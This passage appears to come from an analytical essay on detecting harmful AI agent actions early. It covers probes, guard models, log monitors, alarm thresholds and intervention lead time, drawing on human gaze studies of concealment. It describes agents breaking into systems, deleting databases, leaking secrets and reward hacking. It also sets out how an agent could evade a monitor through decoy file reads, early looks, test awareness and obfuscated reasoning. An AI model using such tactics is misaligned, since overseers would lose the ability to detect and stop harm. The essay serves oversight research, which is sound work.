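The researchers began with pairs of logs that had the same messages and final action and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. In the unsafe version, that description lacked some information. Three guard models could not tell the two versions apart, yet a pattern in their activations ranked the unsafe version higher in up to 94% of pairs. When the researchers made the same change to the description of a tool the agent never called, the pattern was close to useless for telling the versions apart, as it should have been. The guard models' activations therefore contained the relevant difference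 even though their verdicts did not reflect it.

Jiao and Anderson then trained detectors on six collections of labelled logs. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless logs, on a 100-point scale. Their best detector averaged 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the best guard. When they left one collection out of training and tested on it, the detector averaged 65.7 and the best guard averaged 61.1. Most of the detector's advantage therefore depended on training with labelled examples from the same collections as the test logs.

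This method detects harm in finished runs, but an overseer wants to know sooner. *PreAct-Bench* applied the same idea to unfinished records, and its probe did worse than people.

### What each source asks of an overseer

Anyone who runs an agent can get a log of what it read, including a customer of a company that keeps its model secret. Probing the agent requires access to its activations while it works, which *DriftNet* (2026) gives as an argument for its own log-based detector. An intermediate option is to question the agent, which an overseer can do without that access. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) asks a web agent several times at the same point what it intends to do, and checks whether the answers agree.

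The log can also give much longer notice than activations. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent found the credentials a day before the break-in began, whereas Sarfati's probe gives a warning just before the agent writes the command. But for most of what an agent reads, you can't tell from the log whether it will do anything harmful, and activations shortly before the act can be a much better guide. The Sokoban networks show that activations can hold a plan many steps ahead, but for language-model agents, the clearest readings so far concern the next action.

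Labelled examples may be the hardest thing to get for a probe, whereas a rule against searching for other people's credentials needs none. Sarfati had hundreds of overwrites to learn from because coding agents edit files all the time. Break-ins like the six that Anthropic found are much rarer. Developers can make examples by training a model to misbehave. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on one harmless model and one taught entirely from examples of cheating on tasks, then tests it on models taught from a mixture. A probe that learns from staged misconduct may miss real misconduct if the two look different inside the network.

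An overseer with both sources could use the log to decide when to watch more closely. For instance, after an agent opens a credentials file, the overseer could lower the alarm threshold on a probe that reads each upcoming command. Sarfati still recommends backing the probe with an exact safeguard, such as write-protected files, to stop the indirect overwrites the probe misses.

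## Whether the warning comes early enough

An overseer can use a warning only if there is still time to act on it. Lead time therefore has to satisfy

lead time > time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

The time to detect runs from the informative look until the alarm, including any wait for more evidence. The time to decide is how long a person or program takes to judge the alarm. The time to stop runs from that decision until the action can no longer do harm, including, for example, the time a robot arm takes to brake.

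### How long people take to step in

Some of the best measurements come from self-driving cars that alert the driver when they can't handle a situation. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They count takeover time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. In one large analysis they cover, the average was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are also skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average, so a system designed around the average leaves those drivers too little time.

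Sometimes a warning comes too late for even a quick driver to react. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane.

A driver may also ignore a very early alert, mistaking it for a false alarm. These drivers only had to take back control of a car, whereas someone supervising a software agent may have to read an unfamiliar command and work out what it would do, which presumably takes longer.

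### Predicting a lane change

Drivers usually check the traffic beside them before they change lanes. In *Car that Knows Before You Do*, Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2015) used these checks to predict what drivers were about to do. They recorded ten people over 1,180 miles of ordinary driving. One camera tracked the driver's head, because eye movements were too hard to measure reliably. The system also used a road camera, the car's speed, its position and a map. Every 0.8 seconds, it estimated the probabilities of a lane change or turn in either direction. When one passed a threshold, the system kept that prediction for five seconds or until the driver made a manoeuvre.

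When the system predicted a manoeuvre, it was right 77% of the time, on average 3.5 seconds before the manoeuvre began. The sandwich researchers could measure their lead only in hindsight, but this system had committed to its prediction before the 3.5 seconds began, so a live observer would have had all of that time to respond. A typical response takes 2.7 seconds, which would leave about 0.8 seconds to prevent the manoeuvre.

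Much of the success came from the road information. A simpler version of the model predicted 37% of all manoeuvres from head movements alone, 60% from road information alone, and 68% from both together. For lane changes alone, head movements were more useful than road information, with 75% predicted compared with 60%.

The final system also predicted a manoeuvre in about 31% of the samples in which the driver went straight on. Drivers sometimes scan the traffic and then do nothing. They also give fewer cues when they already remember where the other cars are.

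Other studies report lead times of similar size. In *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze* (2018), gaze predicted lane changes about one second ahead with over 75% accuracy. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) describes a model that predicted turns 3.97 seconds ahead, but the model also used traffic lights and steering wheel position.

### A robot arm and a command that runs at once

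The simulated robots' heads settled on their targets roughly two to three seconds before the gripper closed. A human overseer with the average driver's takeover time would often be too late to prevent the grasp, but a program could be faster. As an invented example, if the program needed 0.3 seconds to confirm that the head had settled and 0.05 seconds to decide, and the arm took 0.4 seconds to brake, the total would be 0.75 seconds, so a two-second lead would be enough.

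Software agents can act faster than any arm can move. In the PocketOS case, the agent's search for an access token didn't show how much damage the token could do. The company's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, explains that the token was created to add and remove web domains and that nobody at the company knew it could also delete storage. A human overseer might have needed minutes to find that out, but the command ran as soon as the agent sent it.

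The file-overwrite probe's clearest warnings came even later, within the last sixteen tokens before the command. At 50 tokens a second, that leaves about a third of a second, which is long enough for an automatic gate to react but too short for a person.

### Holding the call

The program that runs a software agent can hold a call until an overseer has decided whether to allow it, and cancelling a call that hasn't run takes almost no time. The overseer can therefore make the lead time for that call as long as necessary.

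A robot can also wait for approval before it moves, but its surroundings keep changing while it waits. In the ball-catching task, the ball reached the catching spot about half a second after the arm started moving, so a robot that paused for three seconds would miss it. Braking an arm that is already moving also takes time.

The hold has to cover every route by which the agent can do harm. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested agents whose operator had told them never to share a secret, such as an access token. Another agent pressed them for it over up to 20 rounds of messages. In the development runs of one model, Qwen3-32B, 44% of the leaks were in the agent's ordinary replies, so an overseer who held only tool calls would have missed them.

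People may approve a dangerous action even when they have time to stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but real users also approve 97% of permission requests.

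### Warning from part of a record

If an agent's early steps show that a run is going wrong, an overseer could start watching sooner. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, built a monitor that estimates the probability that a run will end in failure within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. The monitor reads the prefix, which is the agent's record so far. After each step, it sorts the step by action, tool and result, using 16 or 32 categories that it learned during training. A small network keeps a running summary of these steps and calculates the probability.

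The monitor learns from whether each finished run succeeded, so nobody has to label individual steps. With a horizon of three, the last four prefixes of a failed run count as positive examples and all others as negative. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run is positive. The researchers use separate successful runs to set the alarm threshold, aiming for false alarms in no more than 10% of them.

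The table shows the share of failed runs the monitor caught and the average share of the run remaining at the first alarm. Missed runs count as zero in that average.

| Tasks | Caught, three-step horizon | Run remaining | Caught, unlimited horizon | Run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | over 99% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
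| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

In these settings, 7% to 12% of successful runs set off a false alarm. The average TerminalBench run has about 37 steps, so 62% of a run is about 23 steps. A simpler detector caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left, so a high catch rate alone doesn't make an alarm useful.

Some of the early warning may come from recognising difficult tasks, since every task in the test data also appeared in the training data. Huang, Hu and colleagues haven't measured how well the warning works on unfamiliar tasks or agents.

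PrefixGuard also predicts failure at the assigned task, not harmful intent. An agent could steal data and still complete its task successfully. The researchers checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules, such as changing an order only if its status allowed it. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 had broken at least one rule, while 75 of the 94 failed runs had broken none. A failure warning could still help an overseer decide when to look more closely, since agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 were often stuck.

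### Earlier or surer

Waiting usually makes a prediction more accurate but leaves less time to act. Raghav trained probes to answer several questions about the agents under pressure, then tested them on unfamiliar scenarios. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC was 0.96 for whether the current call would leak the secret and 0.75 for whether the next one would. It fell to 0.67 for a leak in this round or the next, and to 0.53, close to chance, for a leak at any point.

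With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the probe scored only 0.62 one call ahead. Checking whether the agent had just read the protected file worked about as well. At that distance, an overseer could learn little from either the activations or the file request.

In *The Agent Knew*, a probe also forecast violations more accurately closer to the action. Its AUROC was 0.58 just after the agent had read the fact that made the action unauthorised, and 0.94 just before the agent wrote the call. Probes in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) could predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps ahead, but at that distance they were only better than chance.

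For software, holding the call removes much of this trade-off, because the overseer can wait for the best evidence and still have time to use it. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that raised an alarm whenever an agent recalled something from its memory and then sent a message. An agent stealing data from its memory has to do this, but so does one that looks up a deadline and emails its team. The two sequences differ only in the recipient's address, which an overseer who holds the finished call can read before the message goes out.

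### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 93.8% of harmful calls and gives a false alarm on 2.9% of harmless ones. These rates come from the file-overwrite probe, and applying them to harmful calls is only an illustration. The share of alarms that are right is

c·b / (c·b + f·(1 − b))

where c is the catch rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all calls that are harmful.

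In the overwrite study, 6.9% of calls were overwrites. Out of 1,000 calls, the detector would catch about 65 of the 69 overwrites and give about 27 false alarms, so about 71% of its alarms would be right.

If only one call in 1,000 were harmful, the same detector would catch 94 of the 100 harmful calls in every 100,000 and raise about 2,900 false alarms. Only about 3% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.9% to about 0.09%.

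The driving study has the same problem. Its 77% figure comes from 405 manoeuvres and 295 samples of driving straight. People drive straight most of the time, so a larger share of the system's alarms would probably be false in everyday use.

False alarms also add up over a run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per call gives a harmless run of 20 calls a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the calls are independent. In practice, false alarms often occur together. Raghav set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless calls, and 59% of the runs in which the agent never leaked had at least one alarm, compared with the roughly 69% expected if errors were independent.

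A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector will work at a strict threshold. One monitor Gao tested had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action.

### Log, ask, delay or stop

How an overseer should respond depends on the chance p that the alarm is right and on the cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile if

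p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false response

The PocketOS deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Suppose responding to a correct alarm prevents an outage of that length, while responding to a false one wastes one minute if the overseer delays the call and two hours if the overseer stops the whole run. If 3% of alarms are right, either response prevents an average of 54 minutes of outage per alarm. Delaying wastes an average of about one minute per alarm and stopping wastes about 116, so the overseer should delay the call but let the run continue. If 71% of alarms are right, stopping the run is easily worthwhile.

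Logging uses almost no resources, so it suits early, uncertain signs such as an unexpected file request. It doesn't prevent anything by itself, but the overseer can then check the agent's later calls more strictly.

At a 3% success rate, a person asked about every alarm would see about 31 false alarms for each real one and could easily get used to approving everything. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may judge better when asked less often and about larger decisions.

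A short delay leaves time for a second, more careful check. In Anthropic's system, a fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Sending only the flagged actions to a model that reasons before deciding cut this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of just 52 such actions. If the check blocks an action, the agent can try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

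A second check doesn't always help. Raghav paired the probe with lightweight text monitors that read the same material, and halted an agent only if both flagged it. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. Raghav recommends a reviewer with different information, such as one who can read the drafted reply.

Stopping a whole run needs much stronger evidence than reviewing a single call. At the threshold for reviewing single calls, Raghav's probe caught 82% of the leaking calls, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. At a stricter threshold, set to halt at most about one in twenty runs without a leak, it caught 26% of the leaking runs.

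An overseer can also respond more strongly if the alarm repeats. In *The Agent Knew*, the system responded to the first alarm by adjusting the agent's activations and having it rewrite the call. After any later alarm, the system held the call and asked an approver. With one model, Gemma-4, violations fell from 70% to 9% of cases, and the agent still completed all its authorised work. Intervening only once often just postponed the violation. The approver in this test was a program that always applied the correct permission rule, so a tired person would probably do worse. The improvement held when a model acted as the approver and only unclear cases went to a person, who had to answer a quarter of the requests.

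## When the watched agent has reason to hide

Nearly all the lead times and catch rates so far come from people and machines that had no reason to disguise where they looked. Someone who knows an opponent can see their eyes may deliberately look elsewhere. Researchers have tested this in people, first by asking them to mislead an observer and then by paying them to do it.

### Lying with the eyes

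In *How the eyes tell lies*, Foulsham and Lock (2015) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they chose their favourite of four abstract patterns on a screen. Each person then watched a red dot retrace the previous participant's eye movements and guessed which pattern that participant had chosen. Finally, each person made another set of choices, this time trying to mislead the next guesser while still reporting their real favourite.

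Guessers were right 62% of the time about people who had looked naturally. Without seeing any eye movements, they were right about 40% of the time, because people agreed to some extent on which patterns were attractive. When the previous participant was trying to mislead them, they did no better than the 25% expected from chance.

Some participants may have tried to mislead by looking normally and then reporting a pattern they didn't like best. Their choices in the misleading trials hardly matched the tastes of an online panel, though their earlier choices had matched fairly well. But they also changed where they looked. When they picked the panel's favourite, it received 45% of their looks if they were behaving naturally and 25% if they were trying to mislead, which is the share it would get if they looked at all four patterns equally.

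Participants took an average of 5.7 seconds per choice when hiding it and 5.3 seconds when not, a difference that could easily be chance. But when hiding a choice, they tended to look at the pattern diagonally opposite it, especially just before they pressed the button. An observer who knew this could have used it to infer the real choice. The researchers' statistical model couldn't, because it was trained only on honest trials. It was right 78% of the time on new honest trials and 31% of the time on misleading ones.

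In a second experiment, Foulsham and Lock warned 20 new observers that some of the recordings were misleading and asked them to say which. The observers did no better than chance. Even when they correctly identified a misleading recording, they guessed the chosen pattern only 25% of the time. An overseer could similarly suspect that an agent is hiding something but be unable to tell what.

### When being readable pays

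In *Strategic gaze*, Hausfeld, von Hesler and Goldlücke (2020) paid people to hide their choices. Two players saw the same four boxes, and each picked one. An eye tracker followed the first player, and whichever box that player looked at turned red. In a hide-and-seek game, the second player earned a euro if the two picks matched, and the first player earned a euro if they differed. In a coordination game, both earned a euro if the picks matched. Each version of the experiment had 36 tracked players, who played five rounds of each game with changing partners and didn't learn the results until the end.

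Some seekers saw recordings of people who had played without an audience. These seekers found the right box 51% of the time, compared with about 29% when seekers saw no gaze. When hiders knew that the seeker could see their gaze live, the seekers' success rate fell back to 29%. It fell to 25%, the chance rate, in a version where a computer told the hider which box to take.

In the coordination game, an audience had the opposite effect. Players matched 83% of the time with recorded gaze and 91% to 93% of the time with live gaze. Tracked players who wanted to be understood rested their eyes on a box for about two seconds at a time, roughly twice as long as players without an audience. But in another version, both players earned points by choosing different boxes, so a long look could mean "I'll take this one" or "you take this one", and live gaze worked no better than recorded gaze.

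Most hiders spread their looks over all four boxes, making nine to fourteen looks per round when they were watched, compared with about five when they were not. Other hiders stared at one box and took another. When the computer chose the box, hiders who did this won 90% of the time, though that figure comes from only about 20 rounds. The trick gave no clear advantage when hiders chose the box themselves.

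The seekers could have done better with the recordings by picking the box the hider looked at last. This rule, which also worked well for sandwich orders, would have been right 73% of the time with the recordings, but it was right about 30% of the time with live gaze. A simple rule like this can be very accurate until the person being watched has a reason to defeat it.

### Ticket to Ride with an audience

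Boxes and patterns are much simpler than a plan that unfolds over 20 minutes, so Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018), in *Looks can be deceiving*, studied players of Ticket to Ride, the railway game in which combining gaze with planning had predicted people's routes. Each of the 20 pairs played two games with the tracked player's gaze shown on the opponent's screen. The tracked player knew this in only one of them.

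Players who could see an opponent's gaze were better at working out the opponent's plans, but players who knew their own gaze was visible tried to disguise their plans. They looked away from the routes they wanted, looked all over the map, or studied a decoy route. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that people could infer an opponent's goals only if the opponent didn't know about the tracking.

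But deceptive gaze still contained some information. *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* reports that natural gaze improved its recogniser's accuracy by 22%. With deceptive gaze, the recogniser was still 9% more accurate than systems that used only gaze or only moves. The researchers add that deceptive gaze fooled their software less than it fooled people.

### A recogniser that expects decoys

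That recogniser took every look at face value. Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, built a version that doesn't. It gives each possible goal an honesty score based on d, the time in milliseconds that the player has spent looking at it:

honesty = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × (d − 350)))

People normally rest their eyes on one spot for about 300 milliseconds, so the recogniser treats longer looks as possible decoys. Its honesty score falls from 0.92 at 300 milliseconds to 0.5 at 350 and 0.08 at 400.

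When a goal looks like a decoy, the recogniser counts part of the time the player spent looking at it towards the other goals, since the player may be watching the real one in peripheral vision. It then multiplies each goal's share of the looking time by the goal's honesty score and by how well the goal fits the player's moves.

Suppose a player looks at a decoy for 400 milliseconds and at the real goal for 300. Looking time alone would give the decoy a probability of 57%. If the recogniser transfers about a fifth of the suspicious time, the real goal gains 74 milliseconds. Once the recogniser also applies the honesty scores, the real goal has a probability of about 92%, before any moves are considered.

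Le and colleagues tested this on two games. In the first, 30 people steered a vehicle across a grid with three to six possible destinations. They played one round honestly, one disguising their route, and one disguising both their route and their gaze. The second test used recordings of 40 Ticket to Ride players. The table shows the average probability that each system assigned to the player's real goal.

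| Game | Moves only | Moves and gaze, taken at face value | Moves and gaze, expecting decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, honest | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| Vehicle, disguised route | 35% | 38% | 39% |
| Vehicle, disguised route and gaze | 40% | 30% | 41% |
| Ticket to Ride, natural gaze | 20% | 49% | 54% |
| Ticket to Ride, disguised gaze | 12% | 45% | 59% |

In the vehicle game, an observer who trusted disguised gaze did worse than one who ignored gaze. The new recogniser made up this loss but was no more accurate than a system that used only moves. In Ticket to Ride, gaze remained far more informative than moves even when players tried to disguise it.

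Le and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. A player can easily remember one red square on a small grid and has little need to look at it again. Few people can remember all the routes on a map of North America, so the Ticket to Ride players had to keep looking at the ones they wanted.

The Ticket to Ride result needs some caution because the new recogniser, oddly, did slightly better with disguised gaze than with natural gaze. Its formula also compares the total time spent looking at a goal with a threshold based on the length of a single fixation. Over a 21-minute game, a player could easily spend more than 350 milliseconds looking at every route that matters. Treating long looks as dishonest also penalises honest people who study their goal. When the vehicle players behaved naturally, a gaze-only version of the new recogniser gave the real destination 43%, compared with 62% for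 the version that assumed their gaze was honest, but adding the players' moves removed this disadvantage.

Gaze was most useful near the start of the vehicle game. During the first fifth, the systems with gaze did better than the one without it, even in the round where players disguised their gaze. Le and colleagues think that most players began the disguise only after they had got used to the task. An overseer should therefore keep a record of where an agent looks first, since the agent may not yet have thought about hiding.

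An observer could also notice the disguise without knowing the real destination. Players normally looked close to the vehicle they were moving, but much further from it when they were trying to mislead. *Your Eyes Say You're Lying* (Zuo, Gedeon and Qin, 2018) similarly found that people's eye movements changed significantly when they concealed that a face was familiar.

### What it costs to hide a look

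These experiments differ in how much the hider needed to see. In hide-and-seek, the boxes were interchangeable and the player already knew which key to press, so they could look in misleading places without missing anything they needed. People choosing one of four patterns had to look at all of them, so the necessary looks didn't reveal the choice. The Ticket to Ride players had to look at particular parts of the map repeatedly, and their disguise worked least well against software.

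An agent can't get a fact it lacks without looking for it. To hide its plan, it can add decoy looks, look earlier, or manage with what it already knows.

Decoys take time, so they are worthwhile only while

number of decoys × cost of each < value of the fact − cost of the real look

The robot that needs a screwdriver from one of two drawers saves five minutes on average by learning which drawer holds it. If each scan takes a minute, the robot can add three decoy scans to the real one and still save time, but a fourth would use up the gain. A coding agent can open a file in very little time, so if it has a lot to gain, the time decoys take will hardly restrain it.

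Decoys still leave evidence, because the log also records the real look. If an agent opens ten customers' records to conceal its interest in one, an overseer can't tell which customer it is interested in but can see that it is reading customer records. If its task was to fix a date format, that justifies holding its next call. The number of extra looks may also stand out, as it did in hide-and-seek, but it may not in software, where honest coding agents often open many files they never change.

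An agent that tries to hide its plan by looking well before it acts still leaves a record, provided that the overseer keeps the log and connects the look with an action that may come days later. This tactic works only for facts that stay true, such as a network layout that may be the same next month, and not for a temporary access code that will have expired by then. The overseer can therefore change sensitive details often, so that the agent has to look again shortly before it acts.

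If an agent relies on what it already knows, the overseer has no looks to observe. At most, the overseer may notice that the agent went straight to an obscure server without searching for its name, which suggests that it learned the name somewhere else. That clue usually appears only when the agent acts, which is too late for a warning. It also doesn't prove that the agent is hiding anything, because agents also stop needing to look through ordinary practice.

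### Knowing about the monitor and training against it

The people in these experiments changed where they looked because they knew about the observer. An AI agent could do the same if it worked out from its instructions or surroundings that somebody was checking its log. But training can also produce harmless-looking behaviour in an agent that knows nothing about a monitor. If developers penalise a network every time a monitor raises an alarm, training strengthens any behaviour that avoids the alarm. The network may stop misbehaving, or misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

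Developers need different tests for these two cases. An agent that responds to an audience should look at different things when it believes nobody is watching, so developers can compare its gaze in the two situations, much as Hausfeld and colleagues compared recorded and live gaze. An agent that has learned to avoid alarms may seem equally harmless in both situations, so developers would learn nothing from the comparison.

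Laboratories have reported both effects in language models, though not in studies of where an agent looks. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes training models not to act covertly. After training, the models acted covertly much less often, but they also mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so part of the improvement might not carry over to real work. Anthropic reported in the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably in a test.

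The best-known evidence on training against a monitor concerns written reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks while a second model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers penalised the reasoning that the monitor flagged, the first model initially cheated less, but with further training it resumed cheating without writing about it, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

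Agents may also keep looking because they wrongly believe there is a check. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face did this after they had their answer, so an observer would have been wrong to infer that they still needed it.

No published experiment seems to have trained a robot against a monitor of its camera movements, or a software agent against a monitor of its file requests, and then measured whether where it looked still predicted its actions. The closest test is Wiegreffe and Pinter's work on misleading attention weights, but it used text classifiers, which don't plan actions.

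File requests would probably remain more informative under such training than written reasoning did. A model can leave out a sentence about cheating and still cheat just as well, but it can't use the contents of a file that it has neither read nor memorised. But training repeats similar tasks many times, which gives the agent a chance to memorise them. If developers penalise an agent for reading the code that grades its work, it might learn from its rewards what the grader accepts and no longer need to read the code. Developers could make this harder by changing the grader from one run to the next.

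Developers could also keep the monitor's alarms out of training and use them only to watch the finished agent. That removes the direct pressure on the agent to hide its plans, but developers can bring some of it back when they choose which version to release. If they train ten versions and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they may be choosing the best-behaved version or the one whose gaze reveals the least about its plans.
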